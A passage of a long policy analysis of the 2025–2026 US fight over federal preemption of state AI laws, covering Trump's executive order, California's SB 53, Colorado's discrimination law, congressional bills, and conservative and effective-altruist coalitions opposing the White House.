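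| 5(a). Broadband money | States on the list lose certain BEAD funds, as far as federal law allows | The same |
| 5(b). Other grants | Agencies immediately review whether they can attach similar conditions | Agencies review this in consultation with Sacks |
| 6. Communications regulator | It considers a federal disclosure standard that would override state ones | The same |
| 7. Trade regulator | It explains when state laws on AI outputs conflict with the federal ban on deception | The same |
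| 8. Proposal to Congress | Sacks and the White House legislative office draft it; no exemptions | Sacks and Kratsios draft it; exemptions for child safety, most data centre rules, states' own use of AI, and other topics to be decided |
| 9. General provisions | Standard legal wording | The same |

Broadband Breakfast's *Conceptual Redline of Draft AI Executive Order and Final Order* describes clause 8 differently, with exemptions for child safety, data centres and procurement already in the draft. The leaked text has none, and Bullock remarked at the time that it was surprising the draft did not mention child safety.

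Clause 4 of the draft would have had the Commerce Department judge state laws against "the policy set forth in section 1", a long passage that dismissed catastrophic risk and blamed the laws on people spreading fear. The signed order removes that accusation from the preamble and has the department judge state laws against a single sentence about keeping America dominant with few burdens.

Some of what officials cut reappeared the same day in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), including the references to 1,000 bills and DEI and the complaint about the "most restrictive States" dictating national policy. Regulatory capture and catastrophic risk are missing from the fact sheet too, so officials seem to have dropped them on purpose. Neither document uses "doomer" or "effective altruist".

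The White House did not explain the cut. Bullock observed that the AI Action Plan had taken catastrophic risks seriously, so disparaging them five months later would have been a change of course. The accusation may also have been of little use to government lawyers, since courts deciding whether a state law is valid do not usually consider who lobbied for it. Bullock thought the change lowered the chance that the administration would target SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

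### How Sacks defended the order

Sacks made his case in a long post on X on 8 December, three days before the signing. He called preemption a question of jurisdiction and denied that it was an amnesty or a moratorium. He argued that a company might develop a model in one state, train it in another, run it in a third and deliver it over a national network, and that this was plainly interstate commerce. He then answered worries about child safety, communities, creators and censorship, all four of which the signed order lists among the aims of a national law. At the signing he said the administration would fight only the most onerous state regulations, not laws on children's safety.

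Sacks has a point about jurisdiction, since Congress can regulate a product sold in every state. But states can usually regulate it too until Congress acts, which is why they have rules on cars and food. His argument supports passing a federal law, but Trump was signing an order because Congress had not passed such a law.

The reassurance about children was also weaker than it sounded because, as Bullock notes, the exemption covers only the proposal to Congress. The order did not stop the Justice Department from suing over a child safety law, or an agency from withholding a grant because of one.

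Opponents accused the White House of self-interest in return. Governor Gavin Newsom said Trump and Sacks were "running a con", according to KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates*, and his office titled its reply *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025). They had some evidence. Andreessen Horowitz had published the task force's main legal theory in September, and its head of government affairs welcomed the order for giving "builders" space. The firm had proposed a policy that would help the companies it invests in, and the government adopted it. By the reasoning in the November draft, that would also be regulatory capture, although it does not prove that the firm persuaded anyone.

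### Lawsuits, funding and agencies

Andreessen Horowitz's legal theory concerns the dormant commerce clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts infer that states may not unduly obstruct that trade, even when Congress has not acted. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the pigs were raised outside California. Bullock reads the decision as protecting state laws unless they deliberately favour local businesses, which the disputed AI laws do not.

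Supporters of the theory prefer *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a case about an Arizona rule requiring growers to pack their cantaloupes in the state. The decision allows courts to strike down a law if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Andreessen Horowitz argued that laws on the most advanced models, such as New York's RAISE Act, are unlikely to make anyone much safer. Bullock answers that judges normally leave such questions to legislators.

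Bullock's institute began as the Legal Priorities Project, which had close ties to effective altruism, so Sacks might say that Bullock has a stake in the debate. However, Bullock does not defend every state law.

He thought the threat to funding could affect states more than the lawsuits would. It put at risk more than $21 billion in BEAD broadband money that states had meant to spend on things other than building networks. Congress set a formula for dividing BEAD money and did not mention AI laws. To connect the two, the order tells the Commerce Department to explain how varied AI laws endanger broadband, but a duty to publish a safety plan seems unlikely to stop anyone from laying cable.

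States could cite a November 2025 ruling by a federal judge in Rhode Island that the Transportation Department could not make its grants depend on help with immigration enforcement. But the BEAD statute is unusually favorable to the government. It exempts funding decisions from the law that bars agencies from acting arbitrarily, and lets courts overturn them only for reasons such as fraud or misconduct. States might avoid these limits by arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. Bullock concluded that "no one knows for sure" who would win.

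The threat could work without a ruling, because a state might wait years for its money. But the policy, which is directed at "the most restrictive States", is poorly targeted. The threat would work best on small, rural and mostly conservative states, while California could afford to lose the funds and keep its laws.

The two regulators named in the order had less legal authority to override state laws. The Federal Communications Commission regulates telecommunications, and AI is not a telecommunications service. Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption, called stretching the statute to cover AI "a Quixotic exercise in futility". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, but a policy statement alone does not generally override state law.

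### California's SB 53

The capture argument is strongest for SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Anthropic endorsed the law, AI safety groups lobbied for it, and it concerns the danger that Sacks accused people of exaggerating.

The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. It requires the most of those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks and summarise their assessments when they release a new model. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not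 punish employees who warn of catastrophic dangers. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, but it cannot use the law to stop a company from releasing a model.

The law exempts nearly all start-ups, which a law meant to crush them would not do. Its full set of duties applies only to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. For a company at that threshold, hiring ten compliance staff at $300,000 each would cost 0.6 per cent of revenue. Anthropic is well above the threshold and must comply too.

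A better version of the charge is that Anthropic wanted to raise its large rivals' costs. Anthropic's safety plan had been public since 2023, so SB 53 required little new from it, while a competitor without a plan would have to write one. However, Bullock says every leading developer already produced such documents, so the advantage would have been small. A critic could still worry that SB 53 prepares the way for a stricter law, but that would be a reason to oppose the stricter law.

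The law's history does not suggest panic either. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a tougher 2024 bill, and asked a group of academics for advice. The group's leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group recommended more transparency, and SB 53 drew on its report.

The draft order also called the risk "purely speculative", which is true in the sense that no AI system had helped to kill 50 people. But governments often make rules for disasters that have not happened, and asking companies to publish their plans and report accidents is one of the less burdensome ways to find out whether the danger is real. The AI Action Plan had told a federal agency to test models for much the same risks.

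### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

The drafters were wrong to blame the same "proponents" for Colorado's law, SB 24-205, which began as a consumer protection bill and has nothing to do with human extinction. Governor Jared Polis signed it reluctantly in 2024, fearing it would drive away technology companies, according to Fox News' *Trump DOJ jumps into Musk xAI court battle*.

The National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) sets out the law's terms. Developers of "high-risk" systems, those that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, had to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination against groups such as women or the elderly. They also had to tell customers, the public and the attorney general how they did this. Organisations that used these systems, such as banks or hospitals, needed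 a policy for managing the risk and had to assess the systems' effects every year.

These duties would probably have burdened a small business more than anything in SB 53, because a big bank can spread the cost of an annual assessment over millions of customers. The capture argument's claim about burdens on smaller companies therefore fits Colorado better than California, but its claim about spreading fear of catastrophe does not fit Colorado at all. There is no sign that large companies wanted the law in order to hurt small ones.

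Trump's order says the law may force AI models to produce false results. Bullock disagrees, despite thinking the law is "a pretty bad law". The statute defines algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* differential treatment or impact, so it could require a false answer only if some other valid law already did. And a company that explains what its system does is not necessarily deceiving anyone. The Justice Department later made a more substantial objection. It argued that the definition leaves out attempts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", and so permits some discrimination by race or sex while forbidding the rest. A court could take that objection seriously regardless of its view of the law's sponsors.

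### The 1,000 bills

The figure of over 1,000 state bills is roughly right, but it counts all bills introduced. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that supports preemption, counted 1,134 in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That is about 12 per cent. Mondaq's *White House Executive Order Moves To Restrict State AI Legislation* similarly reports that 38 states adopted more than 100 AI laws that year.

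CCIA's headline total does not separate the bills by subject. Mondaq's summary of existing laws includes consumer protection, employment, health care, election interference and AI governance. Earlier examples in the dispute included child sexual abuse material and singers' voices. Laws on these subjects do not depend on a belief that AI might kill everyone.

By a rough estimate, few state laws or bills are about catastrophic risk. SB 53 was the only prominent law of that kind when CCIA counted 131 laws in November, which would be 0.8 per cent. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December, which would make it 2 in 132, or 1.5 per cent. A generous guess of 20 bills would be 1.8 per cent of the 1,134. Laws with a minor clause on the subject could raise these figures a little, but not enough to make fear of catastrophe the source of most state legislation.

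The number of bills is a crude measure of burden and can overstate or understate it. A single California law can affect a company more than fifty laws on political deepfakes do. Supporters of preemption would do better to say which laws cost the most and estimate how much.

| Estimate for 2025 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| State AI bills introduced (CCIA) | 1,134 | 100% |
| Enacted (CCIA) | 131 | 12% of those introduced |
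| Mainly about catastrophic risk, enacted | 1, or 2 with the RAISE Act | 0.8–1.5% of those enacted |
| Mainly about catastrophic risk, introduced | 20 (a generous guess) | 1.8% of those introduced |

### One federal standard without the accusation

People can support a single national standard without believing that state laws come from bad motives. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum* opposed Trump's order but agreed that fifty sets of rules make compliance hard for national companies. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported an example that Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, gave at a debate in December 2026. Some laws require a website to check its users' ages while others restrict it from collecting or keeping the personal information it would need to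 do so, a conflict that even a rich company can't resolve by hiring more staff.

The argument is stronger where the danger crosses state lines, as with the biological weapons that Kevin Frazier had mentioned to the House. The federal government has classified intelligence about such threats and an agency that tests models for them. Developers could report an accident once, to people able to act on it. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah who otherwise defended state laws at the same debate, agreed that the federal government should handle such catastrophic risks.

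This reasoning applies best to laws like SB 53. The November order got this backwards by dismissing catastrophic risk as speculative, when that is the subject on which a national rule makes the most sense.

CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of that (94 per cent) is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI. Suspending state laws will not produce that money if companies are adopting AI slowly because it isn't yet useful to them.

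Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said at the debate that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. Companies would then have one standard, and the public would lose no protections. Schruers worried about needless barriers to AI, so he would presumably want a lighter standard. Both can support "one rulebook" because the phrase doesn't specify the rules.

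### What the order had achieved by late 2026

Agencies missed most of the order's deadlines. Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the task force on 9 January 2026, according to Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026). But Mondaq's *The Curious Case Of Executive Order 14365’s Impact On AI Regulation* (2026) found soon after the 11 March deadline that the Commerce Department had not listed any onerous laws or issued its notice on broadband funds, and that the FTC had not published its statement.

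| Instruction | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force | 10 January | Set up on 9 January |
| Commerce Department's list of onerous laws | 11 March | Missed the deadline |
| Notice on broadband funds | 11 March | Missed the deadline |
| FTC policy statement | 11 March | The FTC put a proposal out for comment on 1 July |
| Disclosure standard from the communications regulator | 90 days after the list | Had to wait for the list |
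| Proposal to Congress | No date | Legislative framework on 20 March |

The White House also tried informal pressure. In February it sent Utah a one-page memo opposing HB 286, a bill by Fiefia that closely resembled SB 53. Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump’s AI ‘framework’ order* (2026) reports that the memo called the bill "unfixable" but gave no legal reasons. A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the state Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The memo may have done more to stop a state safety bill than all the order's formal mechanisms, though bills fail for many reasons.

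The government first went to court in support of Elon Musk's company xAI, which had sued Colorado on 9 April over the discrimination law. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law* quotes Harmeet Dhillon, the head of the department's civil rights division, as saying that such laws made companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology". The department relied on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection and left the argument about interstate commerce to xAI.

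Polis signed a milder replacement, built around giving people notice, on 14 May, before any judge had ruled. EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuit may have sped up the legislators' work. But Polis had disliked the original law from the start, and officials had been discussing changes for some time, so the federal government was not solely responsible for the replacement.

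ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report from June, says the White House had given no sign of going to court against a state's AI law under the order. This is correct only if joining another party's lawsuit does not count as going to court.

In August the Justice Department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) describes the filing as a statement of interest, which lets the government give a court its views without becoming a party. Neither this case nor the earlier one involved catastrophic risk. Minnesota's law was also an odd choice because the White House had said it would not target state laws that protect consumers and children.

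States kept introducing AI bills, and an expert cited by the Associated Press said they had introduced more in 2026 than in 2025. Illinois legislators almost unanimously passed a bill that went beyond SB 53 by requiring an independent auditor to check whether developers followed their own safety plans. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI bill that CCIA had asked him to veto.

### The bills in Congress

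In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Critics in both parties attacked it. Fiefia later said of such a provision, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Congress had still not passed preemption by the end of November 2026.

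On 23 July the pair introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers only developers that train models above the 10^26 threshold, and would bar states from imposing new duties on them to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate businesses that use AI. The argument about cross-border dangers supports a division of labour much closer to this bill than to the moratorium.

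The November elections then changed who would write the final version, because Democrats won majorities in both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On 19 November Trahan published an outline that replaced the ban on new state duties with "floor preemption", under which federal law would displace weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in force. She also planned to add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

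A federal floor would let California keep SB 53 wherever it was stricter than the floor, and let Illinois keep its audit requirement. Companies would gain a national minimum but could still face different rules in different states, which Trump's order had promised to end. Someone would also have to decide which of two laws is more protective, which is not always obvious when one requires more testing and the other more disclosure.

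## Republicans who were not persuaded

Doug Fiefia, whose bill the White House called unfixable, is a Republican in Republican-governed Utah. Sacks had described AI regulation as the work of donors who hated Trump, but that description did not obviously fit people like Fiefia. In the last four months of 2025, it also did not obviously fit Senator Josh Hawley, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon or many religious conservatives.

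### What Hawley, DeSantis and Bannon said

Hawley set out his reasons on 4 September 2025 at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington, a gathering of the nationalist right. He mainly criticized transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to escape human limits, including death. *Hawley Decries Transhumanism as Elitists’ Contempt for Common People* (Adams, 2025) quotes him as saying that the transhumanists' goal "means replacing common people". According to UnHerd (2025), he warned that machines would displace truckers, cashiers and entry-level professionals while "tech barons" gained unprecedented wealth and influence.

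Hawley also had practical complaints about AI. In extracts that his office published as *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5* (2025), he cited a chief executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years, and treated it as an admission by the industry. The prediction matches Dario Amodei's forecast, which Sacks had called exaggerated in May. Hawley was also angry that Meta's internal rules had let its chatbots hold "sensual" conversations with children, and that ChatGPT had, he said, encouraged a teenager to kill himself. He wanted enforceable technical standards to prevent such conversations, and serious thought about age checks. His last argument was that people are "creatures—not gods", and that because there is only one God, no class of men should rule over the rest.

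DeSantis was more concerned with the powers of his state. On 8 December, hours after Trump promised an order creating "One Rulebook" for AI, DeSantis wrote on X that an executive order cannot preempt state legislation. Route Fifty's *‘AI Week’ crashed by Trump-DeSantis battle over regulation* (2025) reports that he also doubted Congress had the votes for preemption because it was so unpopular. He had proposed an "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights" for Florida the week before his post, and he went ahead with it after Trump signed the order. He said "We have a right to do this," according to Fox Business' *DeSantis says Florida can regulate AI despite Trump’s executive order*.

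Ron DeSantis called federal limits on the states "a subsidy to Big Tech", according to FOMO Daily, and thought that without state oversight the companies would gain too much influence over areas such as children's safety and speech moderation. But he accepted part of the administration's case. In MEAWW's *Ron DeSantis insists Florida can advance AI policies alongside federal oversight*, he says Washington was worried about California and Colorado "doing really crazy things" and that he did not expect it to sue Florida.

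In The Daily Signal's *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*, Bannon said that the battle over AI regulation "dwarfs everything else" behind the scenes. In October 2025 he and the broadcaster Glenn Beck signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. That puts Bannon fairly close to being a doomer in the narrow sense, but he is not a left-winger, and few people have done more to help Trump win an election.

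Many conservatives objected on religious grounds. Kahn writes that many Christians regard AI as a kind of "false god". Joe Allen, who covered transhumanism for Bannon's programme *War Room*, thinks the creed should worry Christians because it puts human invention above God's creation. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that works on marriage and children, focused on family life. At the September conference, its scholar Michael Toscano also said that conservatives should learn from labour unions, which had long experience of technological change.

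Other Republicans wanted to be careful. Arkansas attorney general Tim Griffin had opposed the moratorium that summer. TIME's *How Trump’s Bid to Crush State AI Laws Splits His Own Party* quotes him as agreeing that nobody should kill the goose that laid the golden egg, but wanting to "make sure the goose doesn't attack us".

"Effective altruist" describes none of these people well. Effective altruists start from estimates of how much good a dollar does, while Hawley started from a belief about what God made people to be. He also doubted that much of AI's promised growth would reach truck drivers.

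### The quarrel around the September 2025 hearing

Six days after Hawley's speech, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, appeared before a Senate Commerce subcommittee, and Ted Cruz announced his legislative package. Paul Steidler of the Lexington Institute, a think tank, scolded other conservatives in *AI Values Take Center Stage in Senate Hearing, Sen. Cruz Announcement*. He called the hearing a wake-up call for 33 conservative intellectuals who had published a manifesto on technology on 29 January. Toscano had co-written the manifesto, which Steidler thought called for expansive regulation that America had no time to devise while racing China.

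He relied on a reply that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute wrote to the manifesto. Thierer, who had also argued for a moratorium, objected that the manifesto called for "unnamed elites" to reshape society. He also objected that, in the name of protecting families, it hinted at sweeping government action to slow technological change and direct the economy and culture.

This is a better argument than calling the critics doomers, because it addresses what they wanted and who would have to carry it out. A government strong enough to slow AI for the sake of the family could do many other things too, and conservatives have usually worried about that. Hawley would answer that unnamed elites in San Francisco were already reshaping society. The two sides disagreed about whether officials or companies were the greater danger, and the answer may depend on the measure. A ban on sexual conversations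 between chatbots and children gives officials very little power, while requiring a licence for every new model would give them a lot.

Cruz seems to have noticed which way his party was moving. His package promised to defend "human value and dignity" and to revive bioethics in federal policy. WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI* quotes Rachel Bovard, who helped organise the September conference, opening it with a similar appeal to human dignity. Kratsios was less accommodating. Under repeated questioning, he said that American models would be "truth-seeking and accurate", which addresses complaints about political bias but not worries about jobs.

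### "Big Tech", "tech bros" and "accelerationists"

The administration's conservative critics had labels of their own, and some of these were no more exact than "doomer".

Hawley used "transhumanist" much as Sacks used "effective altruist". Each took an unusual creed held by some influential people in Silicon Valley and used it to explain a much larger group. The newsletter Faster, Please! complained that Hawley had made the AI revolution sound like "mostly a transhumanist plot". The complaint is fair, since companies also buy AI for ordinary purposes such as answering customers' emails. But Hawley's proposals on chatbots do not depend on there being a transhumanist plot, and Sacks's complaint about compliance costs does not depend on his claims about effective altruist donors.

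The phrase "Big Tech" appealed to conservatives who remembered tech companies suspending Trump's accounts in 2021. Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran and chair of the group Humans First, said the same billionaires who had "deplatformed" Trump now wanted to develop dangerous AI without restraint. The phrase is a reasonable guess about who would gain most from preemption, but the companies it covers did not all want the same policies. In May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI supported a government testing scheme that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied against.

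Kahn opened his account of that episode with "The tech bros struck back." The phrase mocks a social type without addressing the argument, and it does not describe Cruz and Thierer, who work in politics and policy.

"Accelerationist" is more informative, and some people have chosen it for themselves. Marc Andreessen endorsed accelerationism in a 2023 manifesto. Kahn defines Sacks's version as the belief that *any* federal regulation will harm innovation, which overstates his position. Sacks wanted a light federal standard, and he told CBS News in September 2026 that he wanted "to proceed safely" rather than stop. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* applies the label to Sacks, Andreessen and Sriram Krishnan. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, so a reader who discounts what Sacks says because of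 his investments has some reason for caution here too.

Kremer also told Transformer that Big Tech had "bought off everybody in Washington DC". She offered no more proof than Sacks did when he said donors had bought public opinion.

### The charge that effective altruists paid for the conservative opposition

By 2026 some of Sacks's allies had an explanation for the Republicans who did not fit his account. They said that effective altruists had infiltrated the right. Jordan Schachtel made the case most fully in The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, and Sacks shared one of his articles on X. The argument goes roughly like this:

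1. Effective altruist donors paid for groups that work on AI safety.
2. Those groups set up or funded conservative organisations that wanted AI regulated.
3. They recruited well-known conservatives to make the organisations look home-grown.
4. Conservative opposition to unregulated AI is therefore astroturf.

The first two claims are largely true. The Future of Life Institute's *Institute for Family Studies* (2026) records a $550,000 grant to the think tank for a project called "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI". The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* lists it among that year's awards, along with support for a "faith-informed" initiative in Utah. The money came from an organisation that fears extinction, but whether it was effective altruist money is debatable, because the Future of Life Institute's largest gift came from the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin, not Open Philanthropy.

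The evidence about Humans First is stronger. According to Transformer, Allen began discussing the idea in the summer of 2025 with the two men who run the Center for AI Safety, which had received more than $10.5 million from Open Philanthropy by early 2024. One of them, Oliver Zhang, incorporated Humans First with a colleague in January 2026, and the center gave it a start-up loan. It launched in March as a non-partisan movement. Spitfire News describes an early event where three organisers with left-wing backgrounds spoke while Allen sat in a back corner. In April, Humans First relaunched as a conservative organisation with Kremer in charge.

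In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute invited about 90 people to a New Orleans hotel, where church leaders and conservative academics met union officials, according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), a news story that the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, reposted. Bannon and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, both signed the declaration that the meeting produced. The Future of Life Institute's head of communications told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that no other issue had Bannon, Beck, Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders "fighting for the same thing".

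Kremer denied that anyone had bought her support. She told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that she had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz, that he had not given to the Center for AI Safety for several years, and that Humans First had separated from the center before she joined. She told Transformer that she had not known what effective altruism was until a couple of months earlier. This may all be true, but Humans First had still not repaid the loan by the summer of 2026, and Kremer declined to say how large it was.

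Some of the other evidence against Humans First is weak. In *Fake MAGA?*, Berrien emphasises the group's use of Action Network, software marketed to progressives, and notes that one organiser had come from the climate movement and another had campaigned for Kamala Harris. But Humans First began with both a left wing and a right wing, so left-wing staff and software are to be expected.

The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group that wants strong federal preemption, gave much higher figures. Its report *The $43 Billion Machine* says that a network of effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic has spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. About 86 per cent of the headline figure is therefore money not yet given. The $5.9 billion includes $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient Giving, which also funds work on global health and farm animals. Nirit Weiss-Blatt,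 who counted only work on AI and extinction, reached a total of at most about $1.55 billion. The report's claim that 99.8 per cent of the network's political donations went to Democrats is more useful, because it explains why Republicans were suspicious.

The funding means different things for different conservatives. Kremer became active on AI after people in the safety movement looked for someone to lead the right-wing half of their project. "Astroturf" is a reasonable description of how Humans First began, and conservatives were entitled to know who had founded it. But the group had limited control over the people who turned up. At a protest against a data centre in New Jersey, Transformer found more than 30 demonstrators, few of whom seemed to know anything about Humans First beyond its name. Residents had already been going to council meetings to oppose the data centre.

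The grant explains less of the Institute for Family Studies' position. The institute had been proposing state laws to protect teenagers from social media since 2022, and Toscano helped write the manifesto in January of the year the grant was made. The money probably paid for more research and publicity. Readers of that research would want to know about the grant, as they would about any sponsor.

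There is hardly any evidence in the cases of Hawley, DeSantis and Bannon. The Dossier accepts that Bannon's and Beck's scepticism might well be genuine and rooted in years of commentary, and that the organisers of the coalition "didn't build these views. They harvested them." This concedes most of the fourth step, because it means the views existed before the organisers made use of them.

A second article, The Dossier's *The AI Safety Racket*, extends the charge to child safety bills in Republican states, and says activists used children as a pretext for regulation. Hired lobbyists may have done some of that. But if talking about extinction proves that someone is an effective altruist, and talking about children proves that he is hiding it, no conservative who favours regulation could show that the charge against him is false.

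### What Republicans told pollsters

Both sides claimed to speak for Republican voters. Several polls suggest that these voters were wary of AI, though some of the polls had sponsors who wanted that result.

| Who released the poll | What Republicans said | The sponsor's interest |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2025 | 50% more concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Democrats: 51%) | Non-partisan research body |
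| AI Policy Institute, cited by Kremer in 2026 | 77% wanted guardrails on AI (Democrats: 82%) | Favours regulation |
| Future of Life Institute, 22 May 2026 | 79% wanted government safety tests before release; 87% wanted a power to block models that threaten national security | Campaigns on extinction risk |

Pew, which had the least reason to want a particular result, found almost no difference between the parties. This counts against the view that fear of AI is a left-wing project. The Future of Life Institute's figures deserve more caution, because most people will agree that the government should be able to stop something that threatens national security, and they might answer differently if the pollster mentioned delay or competition with China.

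None of these questions shows what Republicans thought about *state* laws, since a voter can want strict testing and also want Congress to write a single national rule. DeSantis said preemption was unpopular with the public. *The far right is mobilizing against Trump AI czar David Sacks* (2025), a December news story reposted by the Institute for Family Studies, said an overwhelming majority of Americans opposed a moratorium on state laws. Both claims are about Americans in general. The story also reported that pro-Trump podcasters, who rarely criticised the president, had turned on Sacks over the planned order, which is better evidence about the right.

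### The order that Trump dropped in May 2026

On 18 May 2026, Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists published a letter, organised by Humans First, asking the president to test and approve the most powerful AI models before their release. Three days later, Trump postponed signing an order on a milder version of this proposal while company executives were on their way to the ceremony.

Kahn reports that the order would have let developers voluntarily give their models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Sacks, who was no longer czar, had attended briefings on it and had reportedly said he would not oppose it. He then called Trump, fearing that the voluntary scheme would become a licensing requirement in practice and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Trump told reporters he did not want to do anything that got in the way of America's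 lead over China.

These are ordinary arguments about regulation, and Sacks's worry about a later administration was sensible. In the reported accounts, neither man needed to call anyone a doomer to make them. The label would also have been awkward because Bannon had signed the letter and the president's own national security agencies were helping to negotiate the text.

### "Hoax", "psyop" and "panic"

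The dispute intensified sharply in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Amodei called for slower development. On 14 September, Trump responded with a series of posts in which he called AI destroying humanity "a HOAX", claimed there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and blamed China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026). A week later he compared the warnings to climate change and the investigation of his links with Russia.

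Journalists and supporters used the older word, "doomer", while Trump himself says "hoax" in the posts they quote. Basu (2026), *I am the Hoax Buster*, has "Trump's war on AI doomers" in its headline, and Townhall's *President Trump Says AI Will Be Bigger Than the Internet* (2026) says he had forcefully attacked "AI doomers".

Sacks also used other terms that month, telling CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" and that political actors had a reason to amplify it before an election. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested somebody had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation.

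His longest reply was to Amodei and Sam Altman, and Asianet Newsable reproduces much of it. He wrote that they should "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them. OpenAI and Anthropic were setting the pace, he argued, so they needed neither a regulator's permission nor an antitrust exemption to do so. They also had a selfish reason to be careful, because they could face enormous damages claims if one of their models enabled a serious cyberattack. If they refused to slow down, everyone would know that the warnings had been a bid for regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop".

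This is partly persuasive, because a company that thinks its next model is dangerous shouldn't wait for Congress before it stops. But the test at the end is unfair. A company could sincerely fear the technology and still keep going because it expects a less careful rival to take its place. Sacks accepted this reasoning for countries, telling CBS News that if America paused, the Chinese would "race ahead". He did not explain why it should fail for companies. Altman had also said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until 2027 over safety concerns. Such a delay is expensive, so it is some evidence against a psyop, though companies postpone share sales for many reasons.

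Trump and Sacks also contradicted each other on whether AI companies were seeking regulatory capture. In Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*, Trump asks when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". If he was right about the effect, the companies were not seeking capture, because companies capture a regulator to profit from its rules.

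John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working with Democrats on a bill about catastrophic risks, including biological weapons. Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida had joined Bernie Sanders in seeking legislation. The conservative article *Trump Goes After AI Doomers* (PJ Media, 2026) called the talk of a manufactured hoax "not helpful" and said people should listen to the warnings. In Dallas, Allen debated the investor Joe Lonsdale before a right-wing audience, and Smith (2026), in *AI loses a Dallas debate*, thought Allen dominated. Lonsdale blamed complaints about AI partly on "psyops from China", while Allen called AI systems "algorithmic immigrants" that had already broken into other companies. The metaphor was silly, but it shows how easily a critic of AI could use the language of Trump's own movement.

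Allen calls the pessimists in the AI safety movement "doomers". He told Transformer that he had never believed AI would ruin everyone, but that some of their worries were close to his own.

### Whether officials still said "doomer"

Officials and advisers still used versions of both labels in 2026, but their most prominent attacks relied on other words.

| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Words | Target |
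|---|---|---|---|
| February | Pierre Yared, acting chair of the Council of Economic Advisers | "science fiction" | A research firm's scenario of mass job losses by 2028 |
| 14 September | Trump | "hoax", "SICK conspiracy" | Warnings of catastrophe, and opposition to data centres |
| Mid-September | Defense Department | "Americanism, not effective altruism" | Nobody by name |
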